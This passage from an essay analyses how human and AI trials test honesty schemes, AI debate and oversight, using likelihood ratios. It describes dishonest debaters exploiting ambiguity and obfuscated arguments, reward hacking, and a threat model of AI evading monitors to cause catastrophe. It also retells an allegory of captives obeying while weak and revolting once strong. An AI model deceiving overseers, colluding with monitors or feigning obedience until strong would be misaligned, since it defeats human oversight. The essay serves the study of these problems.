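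The same guidance also describes how companies select patients who are likely to respond to the drug. This is sensible for a drug trial but would be a mistake for an honour code, because the people most likely to respond to the code are those who already care about honesty. Selecting them would make a value-dependent code look very good.

### Money and secrecy

Paying people to defect is the obvious way to tempt them, but a larger payment may not make them more likely to do it. In Kajackaite and Gneezy's model, people lie if the money they gain outweighs their dislike of lying and their fear of exposure. The fear also grows with the prize, because people who stand to win a lot wonder whether somebody will check. Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest that a $50 prize may have made cheating look criminal, which would explain why lying increased with the prize only in the mind game.

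They also tried to make some students resentful by having them copy old questionnaires into a spreadsheet for 15 minutes without pay before the die game. These students didn't lie significantly more than the others.

Money therefore works best when combined with secrecy. Together they can remove most of the fear and add some temptation, but they don't affect conscience. Secrecy also makes the data less precise, because researchers can't tell the liars from the lucky winners. At the $50 prize, a scheme with a converted share of 36% would reduce claimed wins from 49% to about 37%. If the researchers knew the base rate exactly, they would need about 84 people to reach an expected factor of ten, compared with about 63 if they could see who had lied.

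Secrecy raises few ethical problems, since it protects the subjects as well. Large prizes raise more, because a sum that overcomes most people's consciences may also persuade them to join a study they would otherwise have refused. Under the FDA guideline on control groups, it is generally ethical to leave patients untreated if they risk only discomfort, are not coerced, and are fully informed. Honesty researchers will struggle to inform subjects fully, because people who know a study is about lying will probably lie less.

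### People who have defected before

Recruiting criminals lowers the base rate of honesty only a little. In *Bad Boys*, Cohn, Maréchal and Noll (2015) tested 182 inmates of a maximum-security prison in Switzerland, 62% of them repeat offenders. Each inmate received ten coins, tossed them in private, and kept every coin for which he reported heads. The ten coins were worth about an hour's prison wages. Among inmates who had first answered harmless questions, such as how much television they watched, 60% of the reported tosses were heads, which implies that they lied about a fifth of their tails. In a similar experiment, men from the general population lied about 14% of theirs. The base rate of honesty was therefore about 80% for the inmates and 86% for the other men.

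The task did measure something real, since inmates who reported more heads had also committed more offences inside the prison. But most of the inmates were in prison for violence, drugs or theft, and an assault conviction is evidently a poor predictor of how someone will report a coin toss.

The other half of the inmates first answered questions such as what they had been convicted of, and they lied on 32% of their tails. Reminding people of their crimes is an easy way to lower the base rate, but it is unkind. Cohn and colleagues suspect that similar reminders after release, such as the loss of civil rights or professional licences, may contribute to reoffending. Prisoners also can't easily refuse a request. The researchers made participation voluntary and promised not to show individual answers to the prison authorities, and any trial with prisoners would need at least those precautions.

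Selection should work better when the past offence resembles the task. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, found that passengers' honesty in laboratory tasks correlated with their honesty on public transport. But fare-dodgers who had just been fined generally behaved more honestly in the laboratory than other fare-dodgers. Researchers who recruit people because they were caught may therefore get participants who are behaving more honestly than usual. Selection also doesn't remove the need for secrecy. The published version of the paper reports that fare-dodgers who care about their image cheat less when the experimenter can check on them afterwards.

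The safest approach is to select subjects within the trial. Drug researchers often start by giving everyone a placebo and then drop the patients who improve on it, as the FDA guidance on enrichment describes. The equivalent here is to run a first round without the scheme and continue with only the people who defected. Researchers have to do this before they assign people to groups, or they will bias the comparison. They also need a control arm of people who defected in the first round, because some defectors will be honest in the second round even without the scheme, and researchers would otherwise credit the scheme for the change.

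Even then, people who have lied once may feel bad about it. A scheme that reforms them has passed a harder test than one that works on volunteers in general, but its success may still depend on whatever conscience they have.

### Opponents by interest and by assignment

Some people would gain if the overseers failed, such as a taxpayer dealing with the tax authority or a tenant disputing a deposit. These conflicts are real, so researchers don't have to invent them or wonder whether the subjects are only playing a role. But people with opposed interests may still share the overseers' values, so researchers still have to measure the base rate. Employees who were handed a stranger's wallet with cash in it had a financial interest in keeping the money, but about half contacted the owner.

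Researchers also have to make sure nobody is harmed just to provide a control arm. In the wallet experiment the researchers invented the owners, so no real person lost a wallet. Where the victims would be real, researchers can borrow a design from medicine in which every patient gets the standard treatment and a random half also get the new drug. Everyone in the trial would stay under the usual rules and supervision, and a random half would also get the scheme. This is safer, but the supervision pushes the base rate back up.

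Another option is to assign the conflict by instructing some subjects to make the scheme fail. Researchers do this in debate experiments when they ask some people to argue for a wrong answer. This is ethically much easier, since everyone can know that some participants are playing a part. The drawback is that someone who sabotages a scheme on instructions is still cooperating with the experimenter.

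An old experiment on hypnosis shows how far such cooperation goes. Rowland and Young had already found that hypnotised people would reach for dangerous snakes and throw acid at an assistant. When Rowland asked 42 people who weren't hypnotised to pick up the snake, all but one were too frightened to go near it, so hypnosis seemed to have an enormous effect.

Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, repeated the procedure with six hypnotised students and six others who didn't respond to hypnosis and were asked to fool the hypnotist by pretending. A hidden sheet of glass protected them all from the snake, and the experimenters swapped the acid for a harmless liquid before anyone threw it. Five of the hypnotised students attempted everything, while the sixth became so upset by a harmless lizard that the experimenters stopped. All six pretenders attempted everything.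 The hypnotist didn't know who was pretending, so he pressed everyone equally hard, whereas Rowland had put much less pressure on his comparison group. Under equal pressure, the apparent effect of hypnosis disappeared. The earlier results were false passes that had gone undetected because the control group was under too little pressure.

Nearly all of those who complied said afterwards that they had felt safe because they assumed that responsible scientists had taken precautions. The pretenders had thrown themselves into the role, and some hurled the container at the assistant along with the liquid, but they didn't think they were hurting anyone. Assigned saboteurs may likewise try hard within the limits they imagine the experimenter has in mind, and never consider a tactic that a truly hostile person would try first. Orne and Evans also found that the experimenter's subtle cues about what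 he expected could largely determine whether people complied. A researcher who wants the scheme to succeed could discourage the saboteurs without meaning to.

Researchers should therefore pay assigned opponents a substantial bonus only if the scheme fails, and tell them in writing which tactics they may use. They should also check that the opponents are making an effort, by having some of them face overseers who don't have the scheme. If the opponents usually win in that control arm, they are evidently willing and able to do damage. If they usually lose, the trial lacks assay sensitivity, and their losing to the scheme is only weak evidence that it works.

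This method doesn't suit every scheme. It is fair to pay people to try to win a debate with a false claim, because the rules for debate are supposed to hold up against someone doing that. But an oath isn't supposed to restrain someone the experimenter has just told to lie, so testing one requires people who lie of their own accord.

### A worked design

The megastudy's best oath had a converted share of about 36% among ordinary people, after the correction for luck, but it's unclear whether it also works on people with little inclination to be honest. Chronic liars didn't respond to the oath in the tax experiments. In the crowd-working trial by Jacquemet and colleagues, fewer people claimed ten heads out of ten under oath, though some who would otherwise have claimed ten may just have told a smaller lie.

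The trial would begin with about 575 people doing the sorting task and reporting their income without an oath. At the megastudy's rate, about 180 of them would under-report it. The researchers would pay everyone according to their own reports and not mention the under-reporting, since a reprimand might make the liars more honest, as the fines seem to have done with the fare-dodgers. A week later, they would invite the 180 back to do the same task for higher pay. (They would need to start with more people if some didn't return.) They would randomly assign 60 to take the oath, 60 to a control arm with no oath, and 60 to read a truthful warning that the researchers will compare their reports with a record of their earnings. The third group tests assay sensitivity, because if the warning doesn't make people more honest, a disappointing result for the oath would be little evidence against it.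 Afterwards, the researchers would explain to everyone how they had chosen the subjects.

Success means reporting the full income. Before the second round, the researchers would publish their assumptions. They guess that 25% of these people would be honest without the oath. If the oath works as well on them as on everyone else, it will convert 36% of those who would otherwise lie, and 52% of the group will be honest. If the oath is inert or value-dependent, the honest share will stay at 25%.

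They would also publish the likelihood ratio for each possible result, comparing "the oath has a converted share of 36% among these people" with "the oath has no effect on them". The table shows examples. The calculation treats every base rate as equally plausible beforehand, so the guess of 25% affects the trial's size but not the ratios.

| Honest with the oath, out of 60 | Ratio if 15 of 60 are honest without it | Ratio if 24 of 60 are honest without it |
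|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1/1,500 | 1/46,000 |
| 20 | 1/17 | 1/900 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 1/30 |
| 30 | 61 | 0.6 |
| 35 | 870 | 8 |

The same result can count for or against the oath, depending on the control arm. If 30 of the 60 people who take the oath are honest, this is strong evidence for the oath when 15 people are honest without it, but slight evidence against it when 24 are.

If the guess is right and the oath works as predicted, the ratio has roughly a four in five chance of exceeding 10. If the oath has no effect on these people, the ratio has about a nine in ten chance of falling below 1/10, and less than a one in a hundred chance of exceeding 10 and misleading the researchers. Without the screening round, the trial would be much weaker. If the two groups of 60 were ordinary volunteers and the oath worked exactly as predicted, with 41 people honest in the group without it and 48 in the group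 with it, the ratio would be only about 3.5.

A ratio of 61 would be good evidence that the oath works on people who have recently lied for money. It would be weaker evidence that the oath is value-independent, because some of the 180 will have hidden only a little of their income, and with some reluctance. The researchers should therefore also commit to reporting separate results for people who declared no income in the first round. If the oath reformed only those who had hidden a little, it would look value-dependent.

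## What have human trials of debate shown?

Debate suits assigned opponents well because half the participants have to argue for something false. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for training AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and only that agent gets the reward.

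Suppose someone asks two agents where to go on holiday, and one says Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali agent replies that the express service takes only two weeks. If the Alaska agent has no answer, Bali wins, even if the judge knew nothing about passport services beforehand.

Proponents of debate hope that truth is easier to defend than a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent while an equally capable opponent looks for its weakest point, and the opponent can narrow the dispute to a point the judge can check. In an idealised mathematical version, a judge who can check only short calculations can still reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems far too long for the judge to work through. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, an agent trained only to win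 will learn to tell the truth. Debate is therefore meant to be value-independent, meaning that it should work even if the agents don't care about honesty.

Researchers measure success in a debate trial by how often the judge reaches the right verdict, because each right verdict is a case in which a debater would have won by being honest. Scoring the debaters on honesty, as in a trial of an oath, would make no sense because the experimenter decides which debater lies. The base rate is how often judges would reach the right verdict without a debate.

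### People in place of machines

In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed using people as the debaters until AI systems could do it. Because the judge would be human in any case, experiments with people could test whether humans judge well enough. A good judge might follow arguments they could never have invented and correct a bias once someone points it out, while a bad judge might reward whichever debater appeals to their biases. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but nobody knew whether people were above that threshold.

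Several of their criteria for a good experiment would keep a worthless form of debate from passing. The false answer has to be plausible and the judge must not know the true one, or the honest debater will win however bad the judge is. The debaters must know more than the judge, and neither should be able to write out a complete proof within the word limit. Debaters should also have no "tells", such as a nervous voice or a long pause before a lie, because an AI might not have them.

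An earlier trial used a game in which two people see a picture of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw and, at the end, one pixel chosen by each. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions. But a judge could also identify the liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since few people can invent a picture that fast. A machine might be able to, so a success that relied on this trick would be a false pass.

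Irving and Askell worried more that people might lie badly, because they lack practice or dislike lying. They wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy, and an honest debater's win over someone who lies badly is little evidence that it is.

### Early debates about physics

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes their attempt at OpenAI to make human debates work in the second half of 2019. They used short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

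Free-form debates didn't reach that standard, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. The dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of their case. The team then made the debaters break their arguments into separate claims and focus on one disputed claim at a time. Dishonest debaters responded by exploiting ambiguity. For example, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its trapped air, and a debater could switch between the two depending on which step the opponent challenged.

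To stop this, the team introduced cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who doesn't know which answer will later be convenient. This is easy with software, but people can't be copied, so the human version either uses a team-mate who has been out of the room or sends the debate back to an earlier point whenever an answer comes as a surprise. The second method relies on both sides acting in good faith, because a debater who was about to lose could keep sending the debate back indefinitely.

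The next problem, described in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, was worse. Barnes and Christiano report that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know contains an error, but in which neither can find it. For example, to argue that a huge composite number has no prime factors, a debater could pick some number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano offer this only as a simple illustration, and think a judge would probably see through it. But honest arguments can also be long and hard to check, so a judge may be unable to tell them from dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano could construct such dishonest arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and had no remedy.

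Neither report gives a success rate that could be used in a likelihood ratio. They are still the best record of what people do when they try hard to win dishonestly, something later trials tested much less.

### Reading questions with a control arm

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) reports a larger and simpler test. Freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for either the right or the wrong answer to a question, with short quotations as evidence. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with each story to choose between the two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the arguments as well. Workers did best when they saw the quotations but not the arguments.

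One possible reason was that the writers hadn't replied to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, allowed five minutes for each judgement, and kept only the better half of 32 judges. Without arguments, the judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly and declined to answer 7.7%. With arguments and counter-arguments, they answered 72.2% correctly and declined 7.1%, which wasn't a significant difference.

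On the questions they didn't decline, judges were right about 81% of the time without the debate and 78% with it, so debate did not reduce their errors. Their accuracy without debate was far above 50% because they could look at the story themselves and had helpful quotations from it. Comparing the 78% with a coin toss would therefore have wrongly credited debate with removing more than half the errors.

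### Two debaters against one adviser

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, made the judges more dependent on the debaters. They used difficult questions about the same kind of story, but only the debaters could read the story. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Before most debates, the judge was close to undecided. The 19 participants, 12 of them members of New York University's debating team, took turns as judges and debaters.

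The baseline was "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The adviser could write twice as much per round as each debater, to keep the amount of text equal. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultations (p = 0.04). Debates were also about a third shorter.

The base rate is the 74% accuracy achieved with consultancy. Debate reduced the error rate from 26% to 16%, so its converted share, here the proportion of errors it removed, was 10/26, or about 38%. With so few sessions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 64%. Assuming all base rates and converted shares were equally plausible beforehand, the results are about 3.6 times as probable if debate is better than consultancy as if the two are equally good. That would raise a 50% prior probability that debate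 is better to about 78%.

Even this assumes that the two arms differed only in the scheme. The researchers didn't randomly assign sessions to the arms. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't devise the consultancy arm until June, and the mix of debaters changed during the study. Practice might have made the later judges more accurate or the later liars more convincing. Michael and colleagues partly checked for such differences, but a randomised trial would have been better.

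Consultancy's score depends heavily on the decision to make half the advisers lie. Lying advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. If half the advisers lied, judges must have been right in about 88% of the other consultations. Had the advisers been free to choose, many would presumably have told the truth. If all of them had, consultancy would have scored about 88%, higher than debate, but the extra successes would have been false passes because the judge would still have had no protection against liars.

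On these figures, consultancy would overtake debate once more than about 86% of advisers were honest. This estimate is rough, because judges who expected honesty would also be more trusting. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested something close to this situation. They told 192 people that an AI adviser was right most of the time, and its first answer was right on three questions out of four. Half the participants also read the AI's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They were right 73% of the time, against 69% for the rest, but the difference wasn't significant. Accepting the AI's first answer every time would have scored 75%. Seeing both sides did help on the questions the AI got wrong, which matter most if the AI may be deceptive.

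### What the human debaters still contributed

Assigning the lies prevents the advisers' honesty from inflating the score, but the 84% still owes something to human cooperation.

The judges were trying to find the truth. Michael and colleagues paid them by the hour and ranked them by how much probability they gave to the right answer, with a small penalty for long debates. This is partly realistic, since debate would also have human judges in real use. But Irving and Askell thought that training an advanced system might take thousands or tens of thousands of people, and it would be hard to find that many who were equally careful. In the OpenAI experiments, online workers hurried through the task.

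The debaters obeyed the rules. The software could enforce length limits and verify quotations, but it couldn't make anyone try to win. A debater could have ruined the debate by secretly agreeing to lose or by contacting the judge outside it. The debaters were cooperating even when they lied, like the students who threw "acid" for the hypnotist. Six of the 19 participants were also on the research team. They may have tried just as hard to lie well, but they had more interest than most in how well debate worked.

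The debaters' skill was also limited. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too easily. The OpenAI team had found one such strategy on physics questions, where a debater can hide a mistake in a long chain of reasoning. It may be less useful in debates about a short story, where an opponent can often settle the argument with a quotation.

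Weak debating can also make the scheme look worse than it is. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In a quarter of these debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer the opening statements. In 52% of the consultations that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a lying adviser, which was the most common problem. Better debaters might therefore make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable. The human trial couldn't test this because everyone in it had roughly the same level of skill.

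### AI debaters and human judges

Replacing the human debaters with AI removes their reluctance to lie, but the AI may be reluctant too. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultations. GPT-4 lied poorly, perhaps partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest. In consultations, judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because an obvious lie revealed which side it was on.

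Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better performances from a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, by having it write 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive. Human judges who hadn't read the story were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultation, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Debate therefore led to 70% fewer errors than no help and 45% fewer than consultation. The 70% includes the benefit of hearing anything about the story, so the 45% is a fairer measure of what a second debater adds.

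In experiments with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI was. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. This supports the conjecture about skill, at least for questions that a quotation can help to settle, but it doesn't guarantee that the pattern will continue. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues (2025) compared oversight in four games and found that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

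*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject about which people already had strong views, unlike a science-fiction story. The participants were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who assessed factual claims with the help of GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultations. Each person judged several claims, so each set of 448 contains fewer than 448 independent results.

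Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream beliefs, but only 4.7 points among sceptics, which wasn't significant. Accuracy rose by about 7 points in both groups after a debate. The advantage differed because consultancy, which uses a single adviser, made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate.

The most recent trial is also the hardest to interpret. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultation.

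The debate group started ten points lower, so comparing the two groups' changes in accuracy exaggerates debate's advantage. A group that starts at 41% would on average improve to 50% if everyone guessed again. The percentages imply that this group had about 92 people, too few to show that its 57.6% accuracy is better than guessing. Two other groups also read a debate, before discussing it with other judges, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Pooling all three groups gives about 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is clearly better than guessing. But only about 80 people took part in consultations, so the study provides weak evidence that debate is better than consultancy.

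The table compares final accuracy in the trials with human judges that used both methods.

| Trial | Debaters and advisers | Right after consultation | Right after debate | Errors removed by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% | 38% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | None |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% | 25% |
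| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% | 17% |

Debate beat the baseline in four of the five comparisons, by about ten points each time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, even though some of the individual results are weak. But in all five the baseline was an adviser who lies half the time, and debate never reached the OpenAI team's 90% target.

### Scoring the reward for honesty

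Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They imagine a scheme called OpenTrust, in which an AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let one of Anthropic's models choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore be more than 90% accurate on such problems while providing no oversight, and nearly all its successes would be false passes.

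Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better an agent does by telling the truth than by lying. The researchers run the scheme once with the agent arguing for the true answer, and record the probability *p*(true) that the judge ends up giving to that answer. They run it again with the agent arguing for the false answer, and record the probability *p*(false) that the judge gives to the false one. The score is

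log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

If the judge gives a truthful agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying agent's answer 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 in natural logarithms. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust, the judge is certain of whatever the agent argues for, so both probabilities are 1, the score is zero, and an agent would gain nothing by being honest.

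This score depends less on the subjects' goodwill than ordinary accuracy does, because the researchers measure what happens in both cases, regardless of how often the subjects would choose to lie. A hundred honest advisers and a hundred habitual liars would get the same score if they were equally persuasive when told to argue each side.

The results from Michael and colleagues allow a rough version of the calculation. The table uses the share of judges who were persuaded in place of the probabilities the benchmark requires.

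| Scheme | Truthful side persuaded the judge | Lying side persuaded the judge | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultancy | 88% | 40% | 0.8 |
| Human debate | 84% | 16% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 74% | 13% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 22% | 1.3 |

With human participants, honesty raises the chance of success much more in debate than in consultancy. Debate's advantage looks larger on this measure than in the accuracy figures, mainly because lying debaters succeed much less often than lying advisers. This result would hold even if the share of honest advisers were different.

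With GPT-4, consultancy has the higher score because GPT-4 lied so badly when it had no opponent. A developer who relied on that score might choose consultancy and then find that a better liar could defeat it. The score depends on how well the subjects lie, though not on how often. Reluctant liars make any scheme look better, and they may raise some schemes' scores more than others.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if a model told to deceive behaves much as a deceptive model would. In their small demonstration, debate scored highest of the schemes they tried, while consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The demonstration used 100 school mathematics questions and a small AI model as the judge, so it provides little evidence about human judges.

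If lying wins, training debaters to win would produce more determined liars than instructions do. Some researchers have begun training debaters this way with AI judges. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high marks by exploiting flaws in the marking. The paper compared debate with ordinary training in which another AI model gives the marks. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

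## What does a failed trial prove?

When a student signs the honour code and then cheats, the odds that the code works change by the same rule as after a success. The likelihood ratio now compares the chances of a failure. If a working scheme succeeds with probability s and the base rate is b, the ratio is

(1 − s) / (1 − b)

Suppose a working honour code keeps 99% of students honest, and 95% would be honest without it. One honest student multiplies the odds that the code works by 0.99/0.95, or 1.04. One cheat multiplies them by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the code had a 10% chance of working beforehand, one honest student raises that to 10.4%, while one cheat lowers it to 2.2%. It takes about 39 honest students to offset one cheat.

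This may look unfair to the code, but the two results balance. Before the exam, the probability of an honest paper is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.95, or 95.4%, which leaves 4.6% for a cheat. Weighting each final probability by the chance of ending up there gives

0.954 × 10.38% + 0.046 × 2.17% ≈ 10%

which is where we started. Bayesians call this rule conservation of expected evidence. If we expected a trial to make us more confident on average, we should already be more confident. An honest paper is about 21 times as likely as a cheat, so the loss from a cheat has to be about 21 times the gain from an honest paper.

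A very hard task reverses the pattern. Suppose the base rate is 5% and a working scheme never fails. A success would raise the probability that the scheme works from 10% to 69%, but has only a 14.5% chance of happening. A failure would reduce that probability to zero.

### Bigger promises, worse failures

How much an instance of cheating counts against a scheme depends on what its supporters claimed. If they claimed that it raises honesty from 95% to 99%, they claimed that it converts 80% of would-be cheats. Each instance of cheating then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by one minus the converted share, or 0.2. Cheating on an easy task therefore counts against the scheme as much as cheating on a hard one, provided the claimed share is the same for both. The table starts from a 10% probability that the claim is true and assumes that 95% of people are honest without the scheme.

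| Claimed converted share | Probability after one success | Probability after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.5% | 0% |
| 80% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| 36% | 10.2% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 10.1% | 8.2% |

The best oath in the megastudy had a converted share of about 36%, so one liar is only weak evidence against it. A scheme for controlling a dangerous machine would need a share close to 100%, and a single defector almost disproves a claim that strong.

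### Decker's aeroplanes and Alexander's demons

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, compares alignment with aviation safety. He argues that there is no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require inspections. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and monitor for warning signs. He argues that if somebody invented flying saucers, engineers would keep them in the air by the same methods, and theorising about them beforehand would achieve little.

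Decker expects AI to go the same way. Developers already train AI to do what they want, and he sees no deep difference between teaching it to write code and teaching it not to kill everyone. He was arguing against *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of capability and use the AI to research alignment before going further.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2026 by asking whether this approach would work on Decker himself. In his story, Decker falls into a chasm and becomes the slave of about ten thousand demons. Few of them are as clever as he is, and they are so slow that a minute's work takes them hours. But they are nine feet tall and exist partly on another plane that he can't reach, so he has no hope of fighting them. They beat him when he makes mistakes in their paperwork, and beat him harder when he tries to escape, until he stops doing either. Pleased,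 the demons decide to make about ten million copies of him and his friends, and to give the copies enormous strength and access to the other plane.

Decker asks three of the demons what will stop the copies from revolting. One replies that they will beat any copy that causes trouble, as they always have. A duke thinks nobody can learn to control strong slaves without having some, and suggests making a few of them informers. An old scholar proposes insurance, with higher premiums for traders who train their slaves badly. Decker asks whether the slaves might obey while they are weak and revolt once they are strong. The scholar beats him for thinking it and considers the problem solved. Alexander ends the story there and leaves the reader to imagine the revolt.

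This captive shares none of his captors' aims, so his obedience can't be a false pass caused by shared values. He tried to escape at first, so his months of obedience since then are good evidence that beating him changes what he does. But he would be equally likely to obey whether the beatings had made him loyal or merely careful, so the likelihood ratio between loyalty and caution is 1. It will still be 1 after ten more years of obedience if he is still weak.

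None of the demons' plans avoids this problem. The demons can beat rebels only while they are stronger. Informers would have as much to gain from a revolt as the other slaves, and insurers would base their premiums on records of how slaves behaved when they were weak.

Aviation engineers rarely have this difficulty, because metal fatigue doesn't depend on whether an inspector is looking. A commenter on Decker's essay pointed out that aviation also has hijackers. Before September 2001, hijacking procedures were based on the assumption that hijackers wanted to land and negotiate, and the September 11 attackers exploited it.

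Decker could fairly object that the demons are bad engineers. He recommends testing before anything goes wrong, and they could give one slave a fake strength potion and watch what he does. If he attacks, they learn of the danger while they can still stop him. If he doesn't, the value of the test depends on how convincing the potion was, and it would be difficult to fool someone who thinks so much faster than his captors. Suppose a slave waiting for a chance to attack would see through nine fakes in ten. He would then pass 90% of the time and a loyal slave would always pass, so a pass multiplies the odds of loyalty by only 1/0.9, or 1.11.

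### Living without proof

Decker (2026) restated his position that November in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He thinks the most likely way for AI to kill everyone is by behaving like a cancer, evading its AI monitors long enough to cause a catastrophe, perhaps with biological weapons or by convincing governments that they were under nuclear attack. He sees no realistic way for this to happen within three years, and wants companies to reduce the risk by paying for more monitoring and delaying when a situation looks dangerous. A cancer resembles Alexander's captive more than metal fatigue does, because it evades control, though it doesn't plan to.

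Decker also accepts that we will never know whether we have solved alignment, because the AI systems doing the monitoring might be scheming with the ones they monitor. He compares this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a visitor to an island who sees the inhabitants point at a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit", or only female rabbits, or it might be a curse. The visitor can't prove which, yet people in this position manage to communicate. Decker thinks we will have to be content with alignment that is similarly good enough.

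He is right that demanding proof would mean waiting forever. But a visitor who has misunderstood "gavagai" will probably find out without much harm, for example when someone uses a different word for a male rabbit. The demons may not get a small correction like that before the revolt. Their problem is also worse than a lack of proof, because another day of obedience from a weak slave doesn't make his loyalty even slightly more probable.

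### What excuses cost

When a scheme fails on people, its supporters can say that the researchers applied it badly, that it relies on retraining or inspecting the agent in ways that work on software but not on a person, or that nobody designed it for humans. Any of these may be true, and each would explain why a scheme that works on its intended agents had no effect on the people in the trial.

Call the probability of this e, assuming that the scheme does work on its intended agents. If L is the likelihood ratio without any excuse, the ratio with the excuse is

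(1 − e) × L + e

because in the cases covered by the excuse, a good scheme and an inert one would give the same results. For the single cheat at the start, an e of 10% changes the ratio from 0.2 to 0.28, so the probability that the code works falls to 3.0% instead of 2.2%.

In a large trial, an excuse makes much more difference if it applies to everyone. For the proposed trial of the oath on people who had previously lied, suppose there is some chance that a procedural mistake, such as showing the oath too briefly to read, made a good oath useless. The table covers two possible results. The brackets show the number of honest people out of 60 in the oath group and in the control arm.

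| Chance of such a mistake, e | Ratio if the oath group does no better (15 and 15) | Ratio if the oath group does much better (30 and 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1/1,500 | 61 |
| 1% | 1/94 | 60 |
| 10% | 1/10 | 55 |
| 50% | 1/2 | 31 |
| 90% | 1/1.1 | 7 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

However badly the trial goes, the ratio can't fall below e, the chance of a mistake. A 10% chance of a mistake therefore turns overwhelming evidence against the oath into moderately strong evidence. The same chance hardly weakens the evidence from a success, because a good result would suggest that people had read the oath after all. Since even a small chance of a mistake can weaken the evidence from a failure so much, someone whose scheme has just failed will be strongly tempted to make excuses, so researchers should estimate e before the trial.

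The more a failure can be explained away, the weaker the evidence a success would have provided. If the oath's supporters say afterwards that there was a 90% chance of a mistake, they must accept that a success would have given a likelihood ratio of only 7. If they say that no result could have counted against the oath, conservation of expected evidence implies that none could have counted in its favour.

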